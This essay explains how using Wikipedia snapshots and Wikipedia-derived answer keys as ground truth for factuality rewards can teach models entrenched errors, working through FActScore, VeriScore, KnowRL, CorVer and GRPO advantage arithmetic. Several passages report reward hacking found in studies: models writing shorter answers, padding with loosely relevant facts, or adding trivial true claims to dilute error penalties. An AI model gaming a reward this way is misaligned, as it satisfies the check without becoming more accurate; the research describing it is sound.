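# Entrenched errors when a reference corpus becomes the ground truth for AI training

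## What it means to treat a reference work as the truth

A language model writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. It can produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and developers who want fewer false ones need a way to tell them apart. Checking by hand is slow and expensive, so many developers compare the model's statements with a reference corpus, a body of text they take to be correct, and reward the model when the two agree. The corpus is usually a copy of Wikipedia. This reward can make the model more accurate where the corpus is right, but where the corpus is wrong, it can train the model to repeat the error and penalise it for correct statements.

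Suppose a bridge in a small town opened in 1931, but a volunteer writing the town's encyclopedia article types 1913 and nobody notices. Months later, an AI developer downloads the encyclopedia, and a program turns the sentence about the bridge into a question with 1913 as the stored answer. The developer's model had already been trained on text that included an old newspaper report about the opening, so at first it answers 1931 most of the time and 1913 now and then. But training now rewards only 1913, so after enough rounds the model gives that answer almost every time.

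Then the owner of a travel site uses the model to write a page about the town and publishes it with the wrong date. An encyclopedia editor sees that the date in the article has no source, searches the web, finds the travel page and adds it as a footnote. The false date now has a citation, and anyone who wants to change it to 1931 has to argue against a source. It has become an entrenched error because training and citation have made it harder to notice and correct.

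This story combines two problems that can occur separately. The first is rewarding a model for matching a wrong reference. This takes only a typing mistake and a stored copy of the article, and it would have happened even if no model's writing had ever been published. The second is model output returning to the reference work, which can happen without any reward. A model with no special training on the encyclopedia might have guessed 1913 by chance, and the travel page and the footnote could still have followed. The problems also need different remedies, because a better scoring rule does nothing about the footnote, and a stricter editor cannot correct a model that has already finished training. When both problems occur together, each makes the other harder to detect. The next developer to download the encyclopedia finds a date with a citation, and a filter that keeps only cited claims lets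 it through.

### How the training works

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web and usually including Wikipedia, and adjusts its internal numbers to predict the next word better. The model may well pick up the false date at this stage, but the article containing it is only one of very many documents, and the newspaper report also influences the model.

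In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces its own answers, a procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each sampled answer is called a rollout. Developers often sample several rollouts for the same question, and these vary because sampling involves chance, which is how both 1931 and 1913 turned up for the bridge. At this stage, rollouts are scored only against the stored answer, so the newspaper report no longer affects which ones score well.

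The score comes from a verifier, which is a program or a second model that compares each answer with the reference. For short answers the comparison can be crude. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), a study of how well models remember facts about obscure subjects, counted an answer as correct if any part of it exactly matched an accepted answer. The study used this rule for testing, but it can just as easily be used to assign rewards. A paragraph may contain a dozen facts, some right and some wrong, so a verifier for longer text first splits it into atomic claims. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, use the term "atomic fact" for a short statement that stands on its own and carries one piece of information. "The bridge, a steel arch, opened in 1913" contains two atomic facts, and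 a verifier can accept that the bridge is a steel arch but reject the year. Developers then combine the verdicts into a reward, using formulas that vary from method to method.

Wikipedia changes constantly, so a verifier often works from a snapshot, a copy frozen on a given date. Semnani and colleagues used the snapshot of 1 November 2024 so that others could reproduce their results. This is good research practice, but the snapshot misses any correction made after that date.

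Ground truth means whatever answers the procedure treats as correct, whether or not they are true. For the bridge, the ground truth is 1913. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), a study of overconfidence in language models, an answer counts as right when it contains the "ground-truth answer", which comes from a stored record linking a subject to an object.

### What Wikipedia promises

Wikipedia's rules don't guarantee the accuracy that a ground truth needs. Its verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, defines verifiability to mean that people "can check that the information comes from a reliable source". Even an editor who is certain of a fact may not add it until a reliable source has published it. An older version of the policy said this more bluntly, "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth", and the phrase survives in a footnote. A source must exist for everything, but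 editors have to cite it in the text only for certain material. This is chiefly quotations and claims that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, and nobody had challenged the 1913 claim.

Critics and editors read this policy differently. MIT Technology Review's *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth* describes verifiability as an appeal to authority, "not the authority of truth, but the authority of other publications". The Wikipedia essay *Verifiable but not false* replies that truth matters a great deal to the project and that an article should not repeat everything reliable sources claim. The policy partly supports this reply, since it requires several high-quality sources for any exceptional claim. But the date of a small-town bridge is not an exceptional claim, so a false date printed in a respectable newspaper would satisfy the rules. Wikipedia's guideline *No disclaimers*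 summarizes the site's general disclaimer as "Wikipedia makes no guarantee of validity".

Wikipedia's articles also don't always follow its policy. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2026) found that about 30% of the claims it examined in the bodies of biographical articles had no support in their publicly accessible sources. El Louadi's *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) notes that more than 604,000 pages carried at least one "citation needed" tag in June 2025, which he considers a sign of transparency rather than weakness. That is reasonable for human readers, because the tag warns them, but a developer who converts a snapshot to plain text may remove the tag while keeping the claim.

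The policy forbids editors to cite Wikipedia in any language, websites that mirror its content, or publications that rely on it as sources. The only exception is for articles that discuss Wikipedia itself. The Wikipedia essay *Wikipedia is not a reliable source* explains that Wikipedia is unreliable because anyone can edit a page at any time, some errors go unnoticed for years, and some may never be fixed. The essay's term for citing Wikipedia or a mirror of it is circular sourcing, because the support for a claim then leads back to the claim. A developer who adopts Wikipedia as ground truth therefore treats it as more authoritative than its own editors do.

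Citing the travel page breaks the ban on circular sourcing, but no one can see where its date came from. Editors can recognise a mirror by comparing the wording, but a page written with a model that learned the date from Wikipedia may share no wording with the article, and an editor can cite it in good faith. A careful editor might still reject the travel page, since the policy excludes most self-published websites. That editor would find it much harder to reject the same date in a magazine whose staff writer had used the same model.

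### Where the answer keys come from

Much of Wikipedia's use as ground truth is through datasets of questions or claims with stored answers. Five of the best known date from 2017 to 2022, and researchers keep using old datasets for years. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), for example, uses HotpotQA, from 2018. The five datasets did not all get their answers from the same source.

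*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) takes its answers from the text of Wikipedia articles. Its questions are queries that people typed into Google. An annotator saw each query beside a Wikipedia page from the top search results and marked the passage that answered it, along with a short answer if the page had one. Google distributes about 307,000 of these as training examples, each stored with its page and labeled by a single annotator.

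*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) also draws on article text, but its questions require two articles. Crowd workers read the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, then wrote a question, its answer and a list of the sentences that supported it. They produced 112,779 examples. In a sample of 100, dates made up 9% of the answers and numbers 8%. Dates also determine some answers that aren't dates themselves. If a question asks which of two magazines started first, the answer is a name, but a false founding year in either article could reverse it.

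FEVER, a dataset of claims rather than questions, ties its labels to article text most openly. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators write claims from sentences in the introductions of popular Wikipedia articles, using a June 2017 snapshot, and then alter many of the claims. Annotators in a second round labelled each of the 185,445 claims as Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. The guidelines for writing claims warned that some of the text might be inaccurate but told annotators, "It is not your job to fact check the information". The researchers reviewed 227 examples and found 91.2% of them correct, meaning that the label and evidence followed from Wikipedia. They deliberately avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting. A developer who rewards a model for every claim that comes out as Supported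 drops this distinction and treats Supported as true.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a dataset that takes its answers from Wikidata, a database of facts that volunteers maintain as a sister project to Wikipedia. Wikidata stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as a film, "director" and a person. The researchers sampled triples of 16 relation types and used fixed templates to turn them into about 14,000 questions. The accepted answers are exactly those that Wikidata lists. The researchers used Wikipedia only for its page views, to measure how well known each subject was.

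TriviaQA is the exception among the five. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collected about 96,000 questions with their answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, and only then gathered Wikipedia articles and other web pages as evidence. A mistake in an article therefore cannot pass directly into the answer key. But the answers are not fully independent of Wikipedia. Quiz writers may well look things up there, and the researchers discarded evidence documents that did not contain the quiz answer, which favours questions on which the quiz and some document agree. In a sample of 200 answers, about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles.

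### Four ways a reference can fail

A reference work can be false or outdated, present a disputed matter as settled, or omit a subject. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others.

The bridge article is false, and real articles contain similar mistakes. François de Bourbon-Montpensier, born in 1492, received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but Semnani and colleagues found a Wikipedia table that dated the title's creation to 1492. Another part of Wikipedia had the right date. A verifier that stops at the first relevant passage would reward 1515 or 1492 depending on which page it retrieved. Such mistakes also reach the answer keys. In FEVEROUS, a later fact-checking dataset, other Wikipedia evidence contradicts 7.3% of the claims labeled "supports".

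An outdated reference was once correct. One model claim in the FEVER guidelines is that India shares a border with the world's most populous country, meaning China. That was correct in the June 2017 snapshot, but by United Nations estimates India overtook China in 2023. A verifier using the old text would now reward a false statement and mark down a model with newer information. A fresh copy can help with this kind of error, and *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) supplies code for rebuilding its question set from current snapshots of Wikipedia and Wikidata. Rebuilding does not correct the bridge's date, which is still wrong in the new copy.

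Errors about disputed facts often arise elsewhere, when an article is turned into an answer key. Where reliable sources disagree, Wikipedia's verifiability policy tells editors to present each view and give it due weight. FEVER's claim writers, however, were told to avoid cautious wording such as "might be" or "is reported that". Under those rules, an article's statement that a painter was probably born in 1480 would become a claim that she was born in 1480. Doubt sometimes survives, as when Yang and colleagues list "10th or even 13th century" among HotpotQA's answers. But a format that expects one short answer encourages certainty, and a model trained on such a key can be rewarded for stating as settled what historians still dispute.

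Omissions are the easiest failure to overlook, because the reference contains no wrong sentence to find. Wikipedia leaves out true facts that no reliable source has published, and its editors may agree to omit verifiable ones. How a missing fact affects the verdict on a claim or answer depends on the design of the verifier. Thorne and colleagues included a separate label, NotEnoughInfo, for claims the reference doesn't settle. In their example, the article calls Shakira Colombian, but people can hold two citizenships, so annotators were to label the claim that she is Canadian NotEnoughInfo rather than Refuted. Natural Questions likewise lets annotators record that a page has no answer. PopQA has no such option. If a person has two occupations and Wikidata lists one, a model that names only the other is marked wrong, and a developer who used that score as a reward would train the model to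 stop giving a true answer.

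## How factuality rewards turn a corpus into a score

A program cannot directly check whether a statement is true, so every factuality reward relies on a substitute. Some check whether a Wikipedia article supports a claim, others check whether any web page contradicts it, and one only counts how often two names appear near each other. The choice of substitute determines which errors in a reference can affect the score.

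### From a test to a training method

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, began as a test that scores a passage by the share of its atomic claims that a reference text supports. A biography with 20 claims, 17 of them supported, scores 0.85. Min's team reported that professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check one model-written biography, and that annotating 505 biographies cost about $2,000.

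Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used the test as a training signal. They sampled several answers to each prompt and scored them with FActScore. GPT-3.5 split each answer into claims, and a smaller model trained for fact-checking decided whether Wikipedia supported each one. The researchers then paired the answers and marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. They used direct preference optimization to raise the probability of the preferred answers relative to the others. In biographies written by Meta's Llama 2, the share of correct facts rose from 68.7% after ordinary fine-tuning to 88.0%.

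The researchers chose Wikipedia for the "relatively consistent and high quality" of its articles, and they used only people and medical conditions with a Wikipedia page. They also equated being factually incorrect with being inconsistent with "authoritative" texts such as Wikipedia. Under this rule, a paragraph that dates the bridge to 1931 scores lower than an otherwise identical one that gives 1913.

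To test whether the model had only learned to exploit quirks of the scoring program, Tian and colleagues hired human raters, who judged a small sample of biographies 58.2% accurate before this training and 84.6% accurate after it. But each rater received the title of the Wikipedia article to check against, so the raters could notice when the program had misread an article but not when the article itself was wrong.

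### Scoring answers against a web search

Tian's team collected its preference pairs once, before training. Most later methods score rollouts during training, usually with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO subtracts the average reward of a question's rollouts from each rollout's reward and, in the standard version, divides by the group's standard deviation, so a rollout's score matters only relative to the others. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

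A model trained this way has thousands of chances to find shortcuts, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study first released in August 2025, describes several. If the reward is only the share of supported claims, the model learns to write short answers, because one correct fact earns the same perfect score as fifty. Rewarding the number of facts encourages padding. When the researchers asked an early model who Leon Wildes was, it called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A model that recited the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question would also score very well.

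To prevent this, they designed a reward with three terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the evidence supports. The fraction measures precision, and the 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero. The logarithm rewards detail, with each further fact adding less than the one before. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one written by the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

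They compared versions of this reward on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. Training on precision alone raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 43.5% of the time. Adding the detail term raised precision further, to 74.5%, but cut the preference rate to 36.9%. Combining precision and relevance gave 68.1% precision and a 54.4% preference rate. The model in the paper's main results uses this combination, with the weight on detail set to zero. Its answers still contained 23% more supported facts than the original model's.

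The claim counts come from VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that uses Google Search as its source of evidence. A larger Llama model extracts the claims and decides whether the search results support them. VeriScore can therefore check subjects that have no Wikipedia article, but its evidence still isn't independent of Wikipedia, whose articles often appear in the search results and whose text many other sites copy. Suppose the search for the bridge returns the encyclopedia article and the travel page, and an answer makes nine claims, eight of which are supported and the ninth of which gives the year. The answer earns 9/10, or 0.9, for precision if the year is 1913, and 0.8 if it is 1931. The relevance term is unlikely to correct this, because the two answers are equally relevant and equally well written.

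### Checking the reasoning against Wikipedia

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Rewarding only the answer can reinforce invented reasoning when the answer happens to be right. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores the reasoning too. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, splits the reasoning into atomic facts and checks each against the most relevant passages in a knowledge base. The factual reward is the share of facts that the passages support, or zero if the reasoning contains no facts.

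Ren and colleagues use a snapshot of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2023 as the knowledge base and call it "ground-truth knowledge". They add 1 point for the right format and subtract 1 for the wrong one. The final answer earns 2 points if correct, 1 if the model declines to answer, and −1 if wrong.

Wikipedia also affects the reward for the final answer. Some training questions come from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions that keeps the answers from Wikipedia but drops the pages. If a question about the bridge were among them, a rollout answering 1913 would earn 2 points, and one answering "I don't know" would earn 1. The correct answer, 1931, would earn −1, and any reasoning that supported it would also lose part of the factual reward.

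Before training, the researchers had GPT-4o discard questions with words such as "now" or "current" and questions that could have several correct answers. This removes many cases where the snapshot is out of date or the answer is open to dispute, but not simple mistakes like the bridge's date.

On 300 questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of short factual questions, training cut one model's wrong answers from 78.00% to 57.67% and raised its refusals from 20.33% to 40.67%. These percentages imply that the model answered five questions correctly before training and five afterwards, so it had learned to decline more often without learning more answers. That is still useful, and teaching the model to recognise the limits of its knowledge was part of the researchers' aim.

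The Wikipedia check seems to have contributed little to this result. When the researchers rewarded only format and correct answers, wrong answers on SimpleQA were already down to 60.67%. On the Chinese version of the test, adding the Wikipedia check to those two rewards increased wrong answers from 41.00% to 58.33%. Adding the check to the format reward alone increased wrong answers on SimpleQA from 74.00% to 80.67%, and the model refused less often. One likely reason is that the check rewards a confident guess surrounded by a few supported facts, but not a refusal with no facts in its reasoning.

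### Penalising only contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the share of supported claims with a single verdict on the whole answer:

reward = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved text, and 0 otherwise

The verifier, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, receives the answer and eight passages from the web. It is instructed to give full marks to information that the passages neither contain nor contradict. An answer that names a person's second occupation therefore still earns 1 if the passages don't mention that occupation. Invented details about an obscure subject can pass for the same reason.

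False statements in the evidence, however, have a larger effect under the binary reward than under VeriScore. In the example with nine claims, the correct date lowered the precision score from 0.9 to 0.8. It lowers the binary reward from 1 to 0, so the answer gets no credit for its other eight claims. Leaving out the date restores the full reward.

The way the researchers gathered evidence introduces another risk. Searching the web during training would have been slow, so they collected pages for each prompt in advance. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. For each prompt, the researchers searched Google using the chatbot's original response, which they call the "ground-truth response", and kept up to ten pages. They had selected conversations whose responses contained checkable facts, but this did not establish that the facts were right.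 If a chatbot had written that the bridge opened in 1913, a search using its words would favour pages that give the same date, and those pages would then count against a rollout that said 1931. The search might also return a page with the correct date, but the chatbot's error would still have influenced the choice of evidence.

Training Qwen3-8B with the binary reward cut the share of incorrect claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. Training with a VeriScore reward instead cut it to 40.6%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 with the binary reward, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had mostly stopped making claims that the test would have marked wrong. The binary reward also preserved general quality better. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, the model's score fell from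 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward.

For short questions, the rate of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, again mainly because the model declined to answer more often. It abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions. When Chen, Asai and colleagues required an answer to every question, its accuracy on PopQA was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

### Counting names that appear together

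All of these rewards rely on a language model to check the evidence. A short run of 100 updates, with three questions per update, 16 rollouts per question and five sentences per rollout, needs 24,000 such checks. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid them with CorVer, a method that counts words instead. They released it in May 2026 and later revised it.

A small model first reduces each sentence to a subject, a relation and an object. For "Michigan defeated Seton Hall", these are "Michigan", "defeated" and "Seton Hall". The program then discards the relation. It takes the main words of the subject and object and counts the places in a fixed Wikipedia snapshot where all of them occur within a set distance of each other, at most 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The count determines the sentence's reward:

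| Times the words occur together | Reward for the sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

A sentence without a usable subject and object gets 0. The whole rollout also earns 2 points if its final answer matches the stored one and loses 1 if it doesn't. Refusals count as wrong. Another term rewards the correct format.

The evidence for using the count comes from an audit of 700 sentences written by Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers looked up claims on the web and judged that 24% of the sentences with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. The count is therefore informative on average, but about a quarter of the sentences with the heaviest penalty were true, and about a fifth of those with a positive reward were false.

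Because the program ignores the relation, a true sentence and its opposite can earn the same reward. Michigan beat Seton Hall in the final of the 1989 US college basketball championship. Fan and colleagues report that "Michigan" and "Seton Hall" occur together 389 times in the snapshot, so "Michigan defeated Seton Hall" earns +0.1. The false sentence "Michigan lost to Seton Hall" also earns +0.1 if the small model extracts the same two names from it. The researchers also describe a trained model's sentence about the Philadelphia Flyers' 1975 championship that had the wrong game number and date. It still earned +0.1 because the small model extracted only "the team" and "Buffalo Sabres", a pair with a count of 16,484.

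The reward for the final answer compensates for some of this. A rollout that names Seton Hall as the champion earns 3 points less than one that names Michigan, whereas the rewards for any two sentences differ by at most 0.3. But this only helps if the stored answer is right.

An isolated mistake in Wikipedia has little effect on the count. Suppose the small model picks out the bridge and the year, and in the snapshot the bridge appears once with 1913, the false date, and never with 1931, the true one. The false date gets −0.1 and the true date −0.2, so the error scores slightly higher, but both scores are negative. A falsehood gets a positive reward only if its words occur together at least 20 times. This can happen when many articles repeat it, but accurate articles can also add to the count, because a sentence denying a rumour usually contains the same names as the rumour.

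The researchers tried putting the relation back. A sentence with a count of 20 or more lost its positive reward if adding the relation's words reduced the count to zero. A small Llama model's accuracy on TriviaQA quiz questions was 66.19% with the original method and 61.34% with the extra check. The drop may have occurred because Wikipedia expresses many true relations in other words. Each version was trained only once, so the result doesn't rule out a better check.

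CorVer raised accuracy for all six models on all five main question sets, with average gains per model of 4.6 to 11.3 percentage points. The researchers also trained four of the models with other factuality rewards, including KnowRL, and CorVer had the best score in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The reward for counts contributed to these gains. When the researchers removed it and kept the rest, the small Llama model's accuracy on TriviaQA rose only from 57.84% to 59.61%.

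Fan and colleagues also suspect that rewards from a judge model are circular. The judge and the model in training have learned from similar text, so they may have the same gaps. For example, GPT-4o-mini accepted the claim that Ella Fitzgerald's mother was called "Height Fitzgerald", while CorVer penalised it because the words never occurred together. This is a good argument for using corpus counts to catch inventions, but it is weaker for errors in Wikipedia itself, because a model pretrained on Wikipedia may have learned the same false sentence that the program later counts.

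### Newer designs and company models

VeriScore and the binary reward have become standard baselines. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a study of accuracy in long answers, uses both. Other researchers have changed how the reward depends on the reference.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) samples answers from the model before training and keeps only the claims that an outside check supports, which become a checklist for the reward. An error gets onto the list only if the model already makes it and the outside source contains it. The bridge error would get on, because the model sometimes answers 1913 before this training and the encyclopedia also gives 1913.

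*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) bases the reward on a marking scheme written for each question, using the question and, where available, a reference document. The scheme lists information that a good answer should cover. A false statement in the document could therefore become something the answer has to include. Leaving out the date, which is safe under the binary reward, would then lose marks.

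*FARCA* (2026) builds on KnowRL and gives more weight to more reliable verdicts. This should help when a verifier misreads its evidence, but it would not help in the bridge example, where the verifier reads the article correctly and the article is wrong.

Companies also use factuality rewards to train models they release. The report on *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, discusses a common formula that subtracts a penalty for the share of false claims from the reward for the main task. A model can reduce this penalty without correcting anything. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, adding ten true but trivial ones cuts the error rate from 20% to 10%. Baichuan responded by weighting the penalty and making its influence depend on how well the answer does on the medical task.

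Meta's study is more specific, naming Google Search as its reference and publishing its code, but it describes an experiment on a small model, not the training of Meta's products. These two cases are too few to show which references the leading laboratories use or how much they disclose about them.

### Testing on the corpus used for training

If a test takes its answers from the same corpus as the reward, it will count an error learned from that corpus as an improvement. For example, if the corpus wrongly gives a date as 1913 instead of 1931, a model that switches from 1931 to 1913 gains a point. The studies differ in how far they avoid this problem.

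| Study | Stands in for truth in training | Stands in for truth in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Wikipedia articles | Wikipedia articles |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Google results | Google results |
| Ren and colleagues | Wikipedia snapshot and stored answers | Stored answers from separate question sets |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Web pages collected in advance | Retrieved text, Wikidata and experts' answers |
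| Fan and colleagues | Word counts in Wikipedia and stored answers | Stored answers from Wikipedia, Wikidata, quiz sites and other sources |

The overlap is greatest in the study by Tian's team, where the program and the human raters both used Wikipedia. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models to judge claims in training and testing, which guards against a model that has learned to score well with only one verifier. But both sets of models judged claims against Google results. Because of the cost, the researchers had no people check the answers, and they acknowledge that training against VeriScore may have biased the model toward VeriScore's quirks.

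Some of CorVer's tests depend less on Wikipedia. Averaged over the six models, accuracy rose by 9.4 points on NQ-Open, whose answers come from Wikipedia, and by 7.8 points on TriviaQA, whose answers come from quiz websites. The gap between these gains should have been wider if the models had mainly learned to reproduce Wikipedia's peculiarities, but this is only moderately strong evidence because quiz writers use Wikipedia too. Another test measured whether the models' reasoning had become more factual, using a 2023 copy of Wikipedia as evidence. The share of supported claims rose only from 83.7% to 85.0%.

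GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with expert-written answers, is probably the most independent test in the group. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the binary reward cut wrong answers on it from 50.0% to 28.3%. When the model had to answer every question, accuracy hardly changed, from 48.2% to 48.8%. The tendency to decline uncertain questions therefore carried over to a test with little connection to the training evidence.

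Whether refusing more often counts as progress depends on the scoring. Fan and colleagues counted refusals as errors, and the average accuracy of one model they trained with KnowRL's reward, Qwen3-4B, fell from 28.6% to 20.8%. Ren's main measure is the rate of wrong answers, so more refusals can make the same kind of model look better.

Errors shared between training and test can't explain most of the gains unless the answer keys are very poor. Suppose a key is wrong on 3 questions out of 100, and training raises a model's score from 60 to 70. At most 3 of the 10 points can come from learned errors, and the other 7 or more are real improvements. But how many of the 3 errors the model learned can't be determined from the score alone. To find out, evaluators need questions on which the reference is known to be wrong, with correct answers from an independent source.

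## What theory predicts when the reference is wrong

A model learns some of the mistakes in its answer key but not others, depending largely on how often it already gives the false answer.

### One question, eight rollouts

Suppose the stored answer to the question about the bridge is 1913, the false year, and the model produces eight rollouts. Six give the true year, 1931, and two give 1913. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to each rollout with 1913 and 0 to each rollout with 1931, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO converts these rewards into relative scores, called advantages:

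advantage of 1913 = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

advantage of 1931 = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, so this update moves the model away from the truth even though most of its rollouts were right. GRPO gives a rewarded answer a larger advantage when it is rarer, so if only one rollout in eight had said 1913, its advantage would have risen to about +2.65.

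If all eight rollouts give 1931, every reward is 0 and so is every advantage. The model learns nothing from the question and keeps its correct answer. Once all eight give 1913, every reward is 1 and the advantages are again zero, so training on the question neither reinforces the error further nor corrects it.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that some variants of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example then become +0.75 and −0.25, which are smaller but have the same signs.

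Training can penalize the true date just as heavily in a longer answer, even though the date changes the reward less. In the earlier example of an answer with nine claims, the precision term divided the number of supported claims by the total plus one, so giving the true date lowered it only from 9/10 to 8/10. If the eight rollouts differ only in the date, six score 0.8 and two score 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.043. Dividing by that small standard deviation gives advantages of −0.58 and +1.73, the same as before. Real rollouts also differ in their other claims, which dilutes the effect of the date.

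### Active and inactive wrong labels

In ordinary supervised training, the developer shows the model the stored answer, so every false answer in the key trains the model to give it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the false answer before the verifier can reward it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, therefore call a wrong label active if the model has some chance of producing it and inactive otherwise. An active label can teach the model the error, while an inactive one wastes the rollouts spent on its question.

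The definition makes this a matter of yes or no, but a language model gives almost any answer some tiny probability. What counts in practice is whether the false answer turns up among the rollouts. The chance of that is easy to calculate if the model's habits stay the same from one visit to the next:

| Chance that one rollout says 1913 | Chance of at least one in 8 rollouts | Chance of at least one in 80 rollouts (ten visits to the question) |
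|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 34% | 98% |
| 1% | 8% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8% |

A long training run therefore activates labels that would stay inactive in a short one. Yang, Zhu and colleagues met the same problem when they designed their experiments. They calculated that even if a model gave each of 400 false answers half the time, a single round of eight rollouts per question would have only a 21% chance of producing all 400. So they created their active labels during training, by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one that the model had just produced.

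An encyclopedia's errors don't adapt to the model in this way, but many of them are probably active anyway. A model pretrained on the encyclopedia has already seen 1913 beside the name of the bridge. A model might also make slips such as swapped digits by itself. A bizarre error from vandalism, such as an opening date of 3019, is more likely to stay inactive if the model never saw it. Using the same corpus for pretraining and for the reward thus makes it more likely that the model has already learned the reward's errors.

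An inactive label is harmless to true answers only when all the rollouts get the same reward. KnowRL breaks this condition because it scores a refusal above a wrong answer. Suppose seven rollouts give the true year, 1931, one answers "I don't know", and none gives the label's false year, 1913. The true answers get −1 and the refusal gets +1. On this part of the reward alone, the refusal has an advantage of +2.65 and each true answer has an advantage of −0.38. Training therefore pushes the model to stop giving the true year, even though the model won't learn the false one.

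### When a faulty verifier still teaches the truth

Developers train on thousands of questions, and most of the stored answers are right. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when GRPO can succeed with a verifier that makes mistakes. They describe the verifier by its true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers it accepts. Youden's index is the difference between them:

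J = TPR − FPR

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. One that tosses a coin for every answer has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones has a negative J.

To see why this difference matters, let p be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. The average reward q is then

q = (1 − p) · TPR + p · FPR = TPR − J · p

A correct answer earns TPR on average, which is J · p above the average reward. A wrong answer earns FPR on average, which is J · (1 − p) below it. The gap between the two is J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so the gap between the average advantages is J/σ. Rad and colleagues combine this with the way an update changes the model's probabilities and obtain an equation for how p changes during training:

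dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. As long as the model gives some right and some wrong answers, every factor except J is positive, so wrong answers become rarer when J is positive and more common when it is negative. When J is zero, the model only drifts. The factors p² and (1 − p)² make learning slow when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong.

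The equation predicts that if J is positive, errors in the verifier slow learning, but with enough training the model should still reach the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier. At a J of 0.5, it should need roughly twice as many steps.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, on 10,239 problems, checked its programs with automatic tests and flipped some of the verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run and eight rollouts per problem. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate problems on the first attempt.

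| J | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction in every setting. The fall to 0.16% is surprisingly steep for a J just below zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the software contributed to it by giving no reward to programs that exceeded the length limit, which would have lowered the effective J. In the two rows with a J of 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more damage than rejecting correct ones, a difference of 1.4 percentage points.

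The other half of the slogan has weaker support. After 1,410 updates, the runs with faulty verifiers had not caught up with the clean one, and the researchers leave open whether they would have. The researchers had also switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their theory predicts that with the penalty on, the model settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J, so a faulty verifier would change the final accuracy as well as the speed.

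### Why a fixed wrong entry is different

Random mistakes tend to cancel out. If the correct answer is 1931, a verifier that wrongly rejects it once will probably accept it the next time the question comes up, but a stored answer of 1913 is wrong every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly criticises an earlier study for modelling errors as random, because the verifiers used in practice usually follow fixed rules.

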